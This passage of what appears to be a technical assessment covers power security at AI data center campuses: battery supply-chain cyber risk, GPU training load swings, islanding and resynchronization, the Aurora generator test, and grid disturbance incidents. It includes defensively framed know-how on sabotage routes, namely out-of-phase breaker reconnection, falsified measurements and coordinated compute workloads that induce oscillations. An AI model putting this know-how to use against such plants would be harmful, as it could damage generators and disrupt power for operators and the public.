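An owner needs to check that these cutoffs are independent. Idaho National Laboratory describes an arrangement in which the gas detectors and emergency ventilation connect to the energy management system, but they should still work when that system fails. Breakers need the same check, because many now depend on digital protection relays instead of purely electromechanical devices. For each cutoff, the owner can test whether it still acts with the network disconnected and whether anyone can change its limit remotely.

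Software can also check the measurements themselves. O'Brien describes a detector that uses a model of the battery to predict sensor readings and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much. This could catch some false data before it does harm. But the detector is also software, so it should supplement the physical cutoffs without replacing any of them.

### The fires at Moss Landing

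Moss Landing has two large batteries next to each other, and both have had fires, with quite different causes and consequences. According to O'Brien, foul play is not suspected in either case, so the fires are evidence of how long a battery failure can last, but not of how likely sabotage is.

The first fire, in September 2022, was at Elkhorn, a 182.5 MW battery owned by the utility PG&E. Elkhorn uses Tesla Megapacks, the same product line the Memphis campuses use. An installer had fitted a vent shield badly, which dislodged a valve on top of one Megapack and let water in. According to PG&E, the cells then overheated and caught fire. Energy-Storage.news' *PG&E intends to put California BESS adjacent to fire-hit Moss Landing project* reports that the fire stayed within a single battery pack. But the whole battery was offline for three months.

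The fire of January 2025 was much larger. It broke out in a building that housed Vistra's 300 MW battery. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) counted 99,858 modules there, with 22 to a rack, or more than 4,500 racks. The fire burned from January 16 to 18 and flared up again on February 18. According to EPA, it damaged about 55% of the modules.

EPA expects the battery removal and the demolition of the building to finish in mid-2027, about two and a half years after the fire. Damaged cells can reignite, and the agency did not report the start of battery removal from the building until September 29, 2025. Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news outlet, reported that crews had removed 34,316 intact batteries and that an independent consultant was still investigating the cause of the fire. O'Brien still listed the cause as unknown in July 2026.

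The 2022 fire is the closer comparison for a campus with batteries in separate outdoor containers. Separation probably limited the physical damage, but the rest of the battery still went out of service. An owner who expects to lose only one container should find out whether the others could keep running during the firefighting and investigation. The 2025 fire is a better guide to what can happen when many racks share a building.

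Unlike both accidents, a deliberate attack could affect several containers at once. Space between containers helps keep a fire from spreading, but it helps much less if a bad command has overcharged all of them. In that case, the protections inside each container matter most.

### The dispute over Chinese suppliers

Most large batteries in the United States, including many that carry an American brand, contain Chinese parts. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that 90% to 100% of battery systems have at least one Chinese component. The laboratory's summary page, *Battery & Energy Storage Systems*, gives China's share as nearly 100% for battery material and over 70% for the power electronics that control batteries.

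The more detailed figures for power converters come from California's list of approved equipment. Chinese companies made 69.4% of the models on it and American companies 4.2%. These percentages count models, not installed capacity, so they are a better guide to what buyers can choose from than to what is installed.

A Chinese cell can be defective, but it has no software or data connection. A Chinese BMS or power converter has both, and its vendor can often connect to it for monitoring and updates. According to the laboratory's summary, digital controls pose the greater cyber risk, although much of the recent federal investment has gone into making cells.

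Buyers should probably pair Chinese cells with controls from another country, but this is often difficult. According to Idaho National Laboratory, vendors usually sell the battery management system (BMS) together with the cells, often don't disclose who made it, and generally don't let the buyer substitute another. Supply contracts may also forbid the company that assembles the battery from inspecting the hardware and firmware, so an American assembler can write its own energy management software and still know little about the BMS code underneath.

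The best-known removal of Chinese batteries was at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. Duke Energy, the local utility, had installed a battery there made by CATL, the world's largest battery manufacturer. The battery was fairly small, at 11 MW with one hour of storage, according to RenewEconomy's *CATL big battery to be removed from US Marine base*. Duke disconnected it in December 2023, less than a year after it entered service, when lawmakers and outside experts raised concerns about CATL's ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

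Two months later, Duke said it would decommission the battery and buy a replacement from a domestic or allied supplier. It also planned to stop specifying CATL products by 2027. Reuters' *Duke Energy to remove Chinese battery giant CATL from Marine Corps Base* (2024) describes this as a response to pressure from Congress. Duke's executives had told congressional staff that they were confident in the battery's security, and CATL said its products had passed rigorous US reviews. Reuters reported no intrusion or malfunction. The case is good evidence of political concern and of the cost of choosing a supplier that later becomes unacceptable, but it doesn't show that anyone misused the battery.

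The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks critics have overstated the danger from Chinese batteries. Villarreal's *Battery Energy Storage Systems from China*, which draws on technical literature, industry interviews and models of possible attacks, finds little evidence of a serious risk to national security. Villarreal argues that a cyberattack would at worst harm the battery itself, not the wider grid. The group's *Batteries enable the renewables transition but can we trust China's batteries* (2024) adds that buyers can manage the remaining concern by combining Chinese modules with a control system from another country.

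Villarreal's argument is more reassuring for a national grid than for an AI campus. A grid operator that loses one battery can draw on other plants. If a campus runs on its own power, damage limited to "the battery itself" could still stop the computers, a serious problem for the owner even if Villarreal is right about national security.

Fox-Penner and colleagues are more worried about suppliers. They cite a May 2025 Reuters report that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries, and they infer that the likely purpose was disruption. The report is a good reason to inspect equipment, since an owner can't protect a connection that isn't in the documentation. But the inference goes further than the evidence, because finding an undocumented device doesn't show why someone installed it.

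The two sides disagree less about what to do. Idaho National Laboratory calls replacing the installed batteries unrealistic, citing the removal of Huawei equipment from American telecom networks, which was underfunded by more than $3 billion. Banning the six Chinese companies that Congress has singled out would also leave about 70 other suppliers, many with limited safety records, so a ban could push buyers toward less reliable batteries. None of the nine experts whom Fox-Penner and colleagues interviewed expected a cost-effective way to move the whole supply chain to the United States. Several favored banning or isolating sensitive components from countries of concern.

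An assessor can therefore start with the electronics and treat the origin of the cells mainly as a quality question. For the BMS, the power converters and the site controller, the owner needs to know who made each one, who writes its software and who can change it after installation. The brand on the container doesn't show any of this. Idaho National Laboratory found that every supplier on BloombergNEF's list of leading storage companies in early 2024, including Tesla and Fluence, had a Chinese source for the BMS, the power converter or the inverter.

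### What a successful attack might cost

The most widely quoted loss estimates come from the same paper by Fox-Penner and colleagues, who work at the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, and Dragos, an industrial security company. Fluence, which sells large batteries, paid for the work. It has announced American production of battery modules, so it could gain from distrust of Chinese competitors. This interest doesn't make the estimates wrong, but it is a reason to examine their assumptions.

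Fox-Penner and colleagues estimate that an outage at a 100 MW battery on the Texas grid would cost $400,000 to $1.2 million a month in lost revenue. The battery stores 400 MWh, enough to run at full power for four hours. The paper's executive summary is easy to misread because it gives the upper figure without "per month" and describes the battery as a "4-hour duration" system. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a four-hour outage could cost up to $1.2 million.

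The monthly figure is correct. It appears in the body of the paper, and The Brattle Group's *New Brattle/Dragos White Paper Provides Critical Cybersecurity Guidance* also refers to "up to $1.2 million in monthly losses", or about $40,000 a day. The press account therefore overstates the loss on an average day by a factor of at least 30. An outage during a price spike could cost much more than the average.

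Permanent damage to the same battery would cost more, at least $10 million. Waiting for replacement parts could also prolong the outage. Fox-Penner and colleagues note that delivery times for some components, including transformers, have grown from about 12 months to as long as 36.

The paper's largest figure is $39 million, for a regional blackout. It assumes that 100,000 customers go without 3,000 MWh of electricity during a 16-hour outage, and that each missing megawatt-hour costs them $13,000. The paper takes the blackout as given and doesn't estimate the chance that an attack on a battery would cause one, which Villarreal considers unlikely.

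These figures don't measure the loss to an AI campus, where the computers earn far more than the battery. At the $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year that Gaffney cites for AI data centers, 100 MW of idle computing would lose roughly $3 million a day. The loss would reach $1.2 million, the most that the 100 MW grid battery would lose in a month, within nine to eleven hours. The cost of an attack on a campus battery therefore depends mainly on whether the computers can keep running without it.

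## How swings in AI workloads reach the power plant

A campus that generates its own power may need its battery even when every turbine is running well. Training a large AI model makes thousands of processors raise and lower their power draw at the same moment, faster than a gas turbine can easily follow. A battery can absorb the difference, and so can several methods used inside the computers. Stable power then depends partly on whichever method the campus uses.

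### Why the processors move together

Most AI training runs on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. A large job divides its data among tens of thousands of GPUs, which each process their share and then all pause to exchange results before starting the next round. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while calculating and can fall close to its idle power during the exchange. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) recorded these swings on NVIDIA H100 computers during a large training job in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. The time between drops ranges from about one second to tens of seconds, depending on the job. Power also drops when the job saves a copy of the model or recovers from a fault.

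Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EasyRider* that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while the GPUs exchange data. A single H100's power draw can fall by that same 80% within milliseconds. On the largest clusters, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, draws power much more steadily than training because the requests arrive at different times. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) finds that inference doesn't create power patterns like those of training. An assessor therefore needs to know what the computers are doing as well as how much power they use, and should check again if the campus switches between training and inference.

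### Why a small power system feels the swings more

Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. It rises and falls with the speed of the generators. When the computers suddenly draw more power than the turbines produce, the extra energy comes from the spinning rotors, which slow down and lower the frequency. When the computers draw less than the turbines produce, the rotors speed up.

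Inertia is the resistance of those heavy rotors to a change in speed, and it gives the fuel controls time to react. A generator's ramp rate is how fast it can change its output, which Jensen and colleagues put at 10 to 20 MW per minute for a fast gas turbine. The speed control can make small corrections more quickly than that, but the frequency drifts in the meantime.

A large grid has far more inertia than a campus with no grid connection, and it spreads each swing over many generators. A 100 MW swing is 0.1% of the load on a 100 GW grid but a third of the load on a 300 MW campus.

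In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) simulated such a campus with a load that swung between about 200 and 300 MW. They first powered it with eight turbines, each rated at 40 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts here), which was just enough for the peak. The frequency strayed from its normal value for long periods and reached 61.5 Hz. Adding two more turbines helped, but Ghosh and colleagues still advise against powering training with turbines alone unless something else smooths the load. The repeated changes in torque could also shorten the turbines' lives.

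Adding a 50 MVA battery and solar system that followed the frequency set by the turbines did not remove the large swings. A 200 MVA grid-forming system, which sets the voltage and frequency itself, kept both within limits with only four turbines running. An assessor should therefore ask whether a campus battery follows the frequency or sets it, and who can change that setting.

There is field evidence that workload swings reach the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes about a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, which showed that data center workloads caused a regular swing first thought to be a grid stability problem. A separate two-hour oscillation came from the power electronics of a data center's standby batteries. The two causes can look alike from outside, so a campus needs measurements from both its computers and its electrical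 equipment to tell them apart.

Regulators and utilities have begun to respond to these swings. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert about large loads in May 2026. NERC named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force the grid to oscillate. Southern Company, a utility, caps a site's slower swings at 10 MW and its faster ones at 2.5 MW.

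The evidence of physical damage is weaker. Repeated swings can in principle make a turbine shaft vibrate at one of its natural frequencies and wear it out, but a 2019 incident is poor evidence that computers have already damaged generators. Jensen and colleagues say that an oscillating load damaged generators hundreds of miles away, while Choukse and colleagues trace what appears to be the same event to a faulty power plant in Florida and report no serious disruption.

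The simulations also need checking against real sites. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents and found no case in which a model of a specific data center, finalized beforehand, had successfully predicted a measured disturbance. The 61.5 Hz result is a good reason to test a campus, but we can't use it to predict how that campus will behave.

### How well smoothing works

The cheapest method to install is software that gives the GPUs filler calculations whenever the main job pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly, which slowed the main job by less than 5%. However, it wasted energy, used considerable computing capacity for monitoring, and could crash the main job if the filler work failed. Oracle uses similar software on its own clusters and reports that it reacts in about 5 milliseconds. The right settings vary between machines, so a hardware or driver change can make the smoothing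 less effective.

Newer GPUs such as NVIDIA's GB200 let the operator set a minimum power level and limit how fast power rises and falls. Choukse and colleagues tested this on GB200s with an artificial workload and a minimum of 65% of the GPU's rated power. They then simulated a 90% minimum on the power recording from the H100 job, which raised the job's energy use by 10.5%. Even at that setting, the GPU's power can vary by about 20% of its rating, so a 100 MW job couldn't meet a 10 MW limit on swings with this feature alone.

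It is also unclear how long the built-in smoothing lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, while Oracle says the smoothing features in some newer NVIDIA racks last one to two years, depending on use. The GB200 has a counter that tracks this wear, and owners should watch it because the protection could wear out before the computers do.

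Batteries in the racks can smooth the load without wasting energy on filler work. Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype that spread sudden changes in load over 30 seconds or more. Its fast response runs entirely in hardware, and software only manages the battery's charge over longer periods, so a software fault wouldn't immediately expose the plant to the swings. But modern AI racks draw more than 100 kW, and a campus would need thousands of these units, so the prototype doesn't show how well they would work at full scale.

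A battery for the whole site can smooth the combined load. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that SpaceXAI uses its Megapacks this way as well as for backup. Some engine suppliers instead add flywheels or synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that add physical inertia.

Smoothing takes surprisingly little energy. A 100 MW swing that lasts 10 seconds moves:

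100 MW × 10 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 0.28 MWh

A single Megapack of about 4.3 MWh, the size estimated above for Colossus 2, holds 15 times as much energy. But each Megapack delivers only 1 to 2 MW, so supplying 100 MW would take 50 to 100 of them. For smoothing, the battery's power and speed matter more than its stored energy. Even a fully charged battery can't smooth the swings if its inverters are offline or its controller responds too late.

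### When losing the battery stops the computers

A battery that smooths the load works all day, unlike a standby battery, so losing it can stop the computers even when the turbines are in working order and have plenty of gas.

The design that Ghosh and colleagues recommend has four turbines totaling 160 MVA and a load that reaches 300 MW. Without the battery system, the turbines could carry little more than half of the peak, so the campus would have to cut its load almost immediately or risk losing all power. A site with more turbines would have enough capacity without batteries, but swings in the load could still push the frequency far enough to trip the generators. A strong grid connection would reduce both risks.

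Jensen and colleagues warn that relying on one central battery to smooth power swings creates a single point of failure. Dividing it into blocks with separate controllers would help, as long as one bad update can't reach them all. In *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, Haggi and Morankar (2026) propose one battery near the computers for smoothing and another near the generators for reserve power. They designed this for reliability, and it would protect against sabotage only if the two batteries didn't share a controller or a vendor account.

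If the battery goes offline, the computers could also switch automatically to a lower, steadier power level, or pause training in stages. The owner should test this fallback with the battery disconnected, starting with a small part of the load.

### Computing software as an input to the plant

A job scheduler controls when training jobs start, pause and stop. At a campus with its own plant, this also affects how much power the generators must supply. The scheduler and the software that limits GPU power therefore belong on the list of systems that can affect the plant, even though a different team usually runs them.

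Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids*, turn the generators' limits into rules for the scheduler. They measure how a simulated generator responds to one step up and one step down in load. To predict the effect of a whole job, they split its power profile into small steps and add up the responses. Jobs that look safe can run, unsafe ones need changes, and uncertain ones get a full simulation.

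Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 2.5 MVA diesel generator with eight configurations and 14 artificial workloads. It gave a clear answer for about 95% of the 40,208 time windows and never labeled an unsafe window as safe. Checking an hour of load took 1.2 seconds, compared with 136 seconds for the full simulation. The same job could be safe with one generator configuration and unsafe with another, so an owner who replaces turbines should recalculate the limits. They have not yet extended the method to several generators or a battery, which a large campus would need.

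*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) also proposes checking a job before it starts, to avoid power swings at a frequency the grid would amplify. Such checks help only if users can't bypass them and the job behaves as predicted.

The table gives engineering judgments of what could happen if each system failed or someone misused it.

| System | Likely effect on the plant | Main safeguard |
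|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Sudden, large changes in load | A separate limit on how fast total power may change |
| Smoothing software | Full swings return | GPU power limits and batteries |
| GPU power settings | Larger swings, or slower computing | Few people with permission to change them; a check before each large job |
| Rack batteries | Small effect if one fails; large if a shared fault disables many | Staged updates |
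| Site battery | Instability or shutdown if there is no strong grid connection | Automatic reduction in computing |

GPU power settings need particular care because more than one organization may be able to change them. On the GB200, both the developer using the machine and the cloud provider can program the power profile. The owner should decide whose setting takes priority and alert the plant's operators when that setting changes.

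### Commands from the power system to the computers

Messages can also go from the power system to the computers. In a demonstration that Ghosh and colleagues cite, a large cloud data center cut its power use by 25% for three hours while still meeting its service guarantees. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes work by the software company Emerald AI with NVIDIA, EPRI, National Grid and the data center company Nebius, in which an AI site reduced its power use at times of peak demand while protecting its priority jobs. A similar link can help a campus survive the loss of a turbine or grid power, but it has to act much faster.

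The same link could let a false command stop useful work without damaging anything. If many computers then returned to full power at once, they could cause another swing. The computing side should therefore accept only a few types of request, check each one against its own measurements of the power supply, and bring the load back gradually.

Choukse and colleagues also recommend a last-resort monitor for dangerous swings. It would first slow the computers and, if that failed, disconnect some. Like a turbine's protective trips, the monitor could cause an outage if someone fed it false readings, so it should use more than one source of measurements.

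### Deliberately induced swings

*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could create harmful swings on purpose by renting many machines in a shared data center and coordinating their workloads. In a simulated grid, large swings pushed some generators' controls to their limits, which made the oscillation worse. Most of the study's other evidence comes from simulations and laboratory hardware.

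In their one small field test, Alexakis and colleagues coordinated some of the processors in a large supercomputer, with permission, and measured the voltage at a laboratory about a kilometer away. It varied by 0.2 volts, which they call modest. The test shows that coordinated computing can have a measurable effect outside a facility, but not that it can destabilize a grid or damage a generator. Neither this test nor the simulated grid represents a campus running on its own turbines, where the same swing in power demand would be a larger share of the supply.

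A campus that trains only its own models is less exposed to malicious customers. The comparable threat there would be someone who gained control of the scheduler or an account that can run very large jobs. Ordinary jobs can also raise or lower their power use at the same time by accident, so a harmful swing isn't necessarily deliberate.

The defenses work in either case. Alexakis and colleagues compare each machine's power record with the total to find which jobs are causing a swing. In a simulated facility of about 420 MW, this method ranked all 3,455 responsible machines above every other machine. They also suggest requiring customers to declare training jobs in advance, and timing the jobs so that one draws more power while another draws less, though this slows some of the work. Providers that limit how much each customer can rent should also verify identities, since one person could otherwise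 use several accounts to get around the limit.

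## Disconnecting from the grid and reconnecting

Disconnecting from the grid, called islanding, can keep a campus's computers running through a grid outage, but it requires several controllers to act in the right order on accurate measurements. The campus immediately loses all the power it was importing, which can disturb its on-site power plant more than any swing in demand from a training job. Reconnecting is more dangerous because joining two live systems that are out of sync can damage the generators.

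### The sequence

A data center begins disconnecting from the grid either automatically, when a protection relay detects a grid fault, or on someone's order, which staff usually have a chance to question. The table shows a typical sequence, based on engineering judgment. Designs vary, and one device may do several of the jobs listed.

| Step | Controller | Measurement it relies on | Safe failure | Visible signs of trouble |
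|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault or receive an order | Relay at the grid connection; control room staff for an order | Grid voltage, current and frequency | A second relay detects the fault; staff hold an order they can't confirm | The relay reports a fault that other meters don't show |
| Open the connection | Relay or site controller, acting on the main breaker | Breaker position and current | The next breaker opens instead | The breaker's status is "open" but current still flows |
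| Balance generation and load | Site controller, turbine speed controls and battery | Power meters and frequency | The site sheds more load than necessary | Frequency keeps falling after the first load cut |
| Run as an island | Turbine controls and grid-forming battery | Frequency, voltage, battery charge and gas pressure | Computing slows down in stages | The battery drains while the site appears to be in balance |
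| Synchronize | Synchronizer, plus a separate relay that checks the match | Voltage on both sides of the open breaker | The breaker stays open | The two devices disagree, or repeated attempts fail |
| Reconnect | Site controller, with the utility's permission | Power flowing through the connection | The site stays islanded or holds its import steady | Load rises faster than the utility agreed to |

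Most of these failures keep the equipment safe but can still disrupt operations. Shedding more load than necessary stops useful work, and a breaker that stays open leaves the campus dependent on its own power plant. A saboteur who wants downtime might be satisfied with either result, as with a turbine's false trip.

Disconnecting from the grid also protects people and equipment outside the campus. If the breaker stays closed during a grid fault, the campus generators can keep feeding current into the damaged line.

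### A campus that is short of 200 MW

Suppose a campus draws 900 MW and can produce 700 MW on site. When it leaves the grid, it has to shed at least:

900 MW − 700 MW = 200 MW

That leaves the plant running at full capacity, so losing one turbine would create a new shortage. If the owner wants enough reserve to cover the loss of a 50 MW unit, the site has to shed 250 MW, bringing the load down to 650 MW. Load is often shed in blocks. If each block is 60 MW, four remove only 240 MW, so the site controller has to drop five, or 300 MW.

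The full 700 MW may not be available when the campus disconnects from the grid. If the turbines were producing 400 MW and the grid was supplying 500 MW, the campus would suddenly be 500 MW short. A 300 MW battery would reduce the shortage to 200 MW while more turbines start. Without the battery, the site would have to shed at least 500 MW of load and bring 300 MW back later.

Haggi and Morankar include separate battery reserves for this kind of bridging and for restarting after a blackout. An owner who counts the same stored energy for both purposes may find the battery empty when the second need comes. Standby batteries near the computers can also help. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* that AI data centers need some standby systems that last longer than traditional ones, partly to give on-site generators more time to start.

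The turbines also speed up if they generate more power than the site uses, which happens if the plant was exporting power before it disconnected or if the computers switch to their standby batteries during the fault. The speed controls have to cut the fuel quickly, or the battery has to absorb the surplus, before overspeed protection shuts the turbines down. The switch to standby batteries, which protects the computers, can therefore help shut down the plant that should power them next.

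A false measurement can also upset the balance. If the site controller receives a figure of 800 MW for the available supply when only 700 MW is available, it will shed 100 MW too little load and the frequency will fall. Relays on individual circuits can disconnect load when the frequency gets too low. They use their own measurements and need no network connection, so they should still work if the site controller fails, provided it can't change their settings. The owner has to choose which circuits the relays disconnect first, since any computers that stay on still need cooling.

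### Synchronizing with the grid

Before reconnecting, the island has to match the grid in voltage, frequency and phase. Phase is the point a system has reached in its cycle. Two systems can have the same frequency and still be out of phase, just as two clocks can run at the same speed and show different times.

Adding a turbine to a running plant requires synchronizing only that machine, but reconnecting an islanded campus requires synchronizing the whole campus, including a load that may still be fluctuating. The grid is far too large to adjust, so the site controller adjusts the turbines or the grid-forming battery until the campus matches the grid's voltage, frequency and phase. The synchronizer then closes the breaker at the grid connection.

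A separate sync-check relay should keep the breaker from closing if the site's power is poorly matched to the grid's. It gives the best protection when it has its own voltage sensors and when no one who can adjust the synchronizer can also change the relay's limits. Faulty wiring in shared sensors could make a bad match look good on every screen, so commissioning staff should verify the wiring before the first connection.

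Some campuses will add this equipment after they open. *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta* (Walton, 2026) describes a plant that is due to start islanded in 2027 and could join the grid later. Musk says Colossus 2 is already making a similar change. An assessment made while a site is islanded would leave out the main grid breaker and its relays, so the owner needs a new assessment before the connection goes live.

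The wait for a connection can also grow. In August 2026, Texas's governor ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited ERCOT's 474 GW queue (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A pause like this could keep a campus operating as an island for much longer than the few months it had planned.

### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that reconnecting a generator out of phase can severely damage it. In the test, called Aurora, they connected a diesel generator of about 2.25 MW to an electrical network, then used computer commands to open its breaker and close it again while the generator was out of phase. The network forced the rotor back into step, which stressed the shaft far more than normal operation does. The generator shook, threw off parts and smoked, and was left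 too badly damaged to run.

CNN broadcast a video of the test that September. NERC had already warned utilities about the problem, and it issued another alert in 2010. Utilities reviewed who could operate breakers remotely and how their relays would respond to an out-of-step reconnection. Manufacturers offered relays designed to detect one and isolate the generator.

The test is strong evidence that breaker commands can destroy a generator, even if nobody touches the generator's own controls. It is weaker evidence about a modern gas plant with working protection, because the engineers damaged one small diesel generator and their setup allowed a reconnection that a properly configured sync-check relay should block. Nobody has published a comparable test on a large, fully protected turbine plant.

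The same physics applies to gas turbines because they drive the same general kind of generator. A campus may also have dozens of them behind one grid breaker, so a bad reconnection could stress many machines at once. Batteries have no rotor to damage, although their inverters could trip or fail. The owner should therefore check whether the protection against a bad reconnection is independent of the controls that close the breaker.

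### Restarting after a full blackout

If an island collapses while the grid is down, the campus needs a black start, a restart with no outside power. A diesel generator or a grid-forming battery that still has charge typically powers the turbines' starter motors.

Staff first find out why the island failed and open breakers to divide the campus into sections, so that the first power source doesn't have to supply everything. They then energize a small section, start one turbine and give it a modest, steady load, such as cooling pumps. Each additional turbine must synchronize with those already running. Staff restart the computers in blocks once their cooling works, and reconnect the campus to the grid when the utility allows it.

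Whether the site controller runs this process or staff do it by hand, it relies on voltage and frequency readings from a network that is only partly live. If the process fails, the safe outcome is for the first power source to trip, leaving the site dark but undamaged. Staff should stop if the frequency drops sharply as each block of load comes on, or if a breaker's reported position doesn't match the measured current.

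A restart can fail for lack of stored energy. The large battery may have used up its charge supporting the site after it disconnected from the grid. The smaller batteries that power the relays and breaker controls can also run down in a long blackout. Without them, the site may have no working electrical protection, even if its turbines are ready to start.

Suspected sabotage slows the restart because staff first have to compare the controllers' settings and software with trusted copies. Restarting with an altered controller could repeat the failure or damage equipment that survived the shutdown. A grid-only campus would also have to check its equipment, but its diesel generators normally start from their own batteries, so it has fewer steps before the first power returns.

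### How data centers disturbed the grid in Northern Virginia

An ordinary protective response can cause a large disturbance without any attacker. On July 10, 2024, equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, about 1,500 MW of data center load then left the grid unexpectedly. The data centers' own controls, not the utility's equipment, disconnected the load and moved it to backup power.

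The line's controls tried several times to put it back into service, and each attempt caused another brief drop in voltage. Many of the data centers had controls that count these drops and switch the site to backup power after a certain number, which explains most of the loss. About 1,260 MW dropped off at nearly the same moment and stayed off for hours because the controls required someone to reconnect each site manually.

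NERC also found that battery-based standby systems usually return to the grid automatically when the voltage recovers, while systems with a flywheel and diesel engine typically need someone to switch them back. In an island, the type of standby system determines whether the turbines get their load back gradually, suddenly or only after staff intervene.

Grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and operators had to lower the voltage. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level. But planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, and losing this much load was new to them.

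A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 MW of load disconnected, the largest such loss ever experienced by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region. Part of a 230-kilovolt line had pulled loose, apparently because badly tightened bolts let a fitting overheat. In Dominion's preliminary account, 2,970 MW disconnected first. The sudden drop in load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These figures are approximate and add up to slightly more than the total.

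Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. Dominion found that the line's protection had worked as designed, but that one data center had fed current back into the fault three times, for reasons Dominion did not give. A clean separation from the grid should prevent a site from feeding current into a fault, a hazard that deserves particular attention at a campus with large generators.

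Similar events have occurred in Texas, where the grid operator ERCOT has counted 28 since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of large computing load tripped, according to Utility Dive. The law firm Willkie notes in *FERC orders new reliability standards for data centers and other computational loads* (2026) that these drops in load can happen within seconds, leaving grid operators little or no time to respond. One 900 MW campus that islanded without warning would remove 60% as much load as the Virginia data centers together did in 2024.

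Regulators increasingly want data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, which is called ride-through. Texas approved ride-through rules in July 2026, and PJM expects NERC to include ride-through requirements in its standards in 2027. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a NERC draft recommends the Texas rules as a baseline. The Texas rules also cover how load returns after a disturbance, because a rapid return can disrupt the grid again.

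These requirements limit how readily a campus can disconnect from the grid and run on its own power. Settings that disconnect it at the first dip in voltage may protect the computers but violate the rules. An owner who makes the settings more tolerant has to confirm that the generators and standby batteries can handle the disturbance too.

### Who can order a campus to disconnect or use less power

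The grid operator usually sends an emergency order to the utility, which passes it to the campus or acts on it directly. The utility can open breakers on its own side of the connection, so the campus can't always prevent a disconnection and has to be ready for one. The US Department of Energy also has emergency powers over electricity supply, which can affect how on-site generators run.

Texas has unusually detailed rules. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, sets standards for new or expanded connections above a threshold of 75 MW, which regulators may lower. It provides for several kinds of reduction, each with its own conditions:

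- In a grid emergency, ERCOT can tell a utility to make a large customer run its backup generators or reduce its load. ERCOT must first use its available market services, except those that respond to frequency. The rule covers backup plants that can't export power and can serve at least half of the site's demand, and it doesn't override pollution limits.
- When ERCOT orders utilities to cut off customers to protect the grid, they need a way to curtail large loads that connect at transmission voltage. This applies to loads connected after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and gas facilities. The utility must coordinate with the customer where feasible.
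- ERCOT must develop a service that buys reductions from customers of at least 75 MW before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.
- A new large load that connects behind the meter at an existing power plant may have to reduce its demand during certain events, as a condition of regulatory approval.

Two parts of a campus can fall under different rules. Stargate Abilene's first 200 MW started up before the cutoff for the curtailment equipment requirement. Later buildings are more likely to be covered, depending on how the utility and ERCOT treat an expansion. Letting the turbines export power could also take them outside the law's definition of backup generation.

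The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205* puts the law's conditions on shared sites into effect, and the commission has already applied them. In a July 2026 case about an AI load beside a wind project, it decided that a second load on the site could not simply stay online while the first cut its demand, according to Utility Dive. Leaving the second load on would have kept generation from the grid during an emergency.

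Other Texas rules are still changing. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) lists, among actions "taken and underway", a mandate for new data centers to cut power quickly when ERCOT instructs them to. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2026) propose limits on how fast certain controllable loads may change their demand. An earlier proposal, in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025), would have created a separate class of customers who register to curtail early. An owner should confirm which requirements are in force before programming them into the site controller.

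ERCOT's power to disconnect a site for poor ride-through is also in dispute. Under the July 2026 rules, ERCOT can order a load that poses an imminent risk off the grid and keep it off until the owner demonstrates compliance. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that regulators lack the authority to impose such requirements directly on retail customers. Commission staff replied that their delegated authority was sufficient. But the commission and ERCOT have asked legislators to clarify that authority, so the legal question may not be settled.

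### Colossus and TVA

The reported plan at Memphis is to use batteries when TVA asks large customers to reduce demand. Novaknown, citing Canary Media's reporting, writes that the batteries could let Colossus 2 disconnect from the grid for four hours. This is plausible, because the 720 Megapacks in the July 2026 image would hold about 3,100 MWh at 4.3 MWh each. If all were full and working, they could supply roughly 775 MW for four hours.

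This is evidence of what the battery could do, but it doesn't show how TVA and SpaceXAI have used it. The large TVA connection was still under way in late November, and there seems to be no public record of the campus islanding at TVA's request, or of the notice and verification such a request would require.

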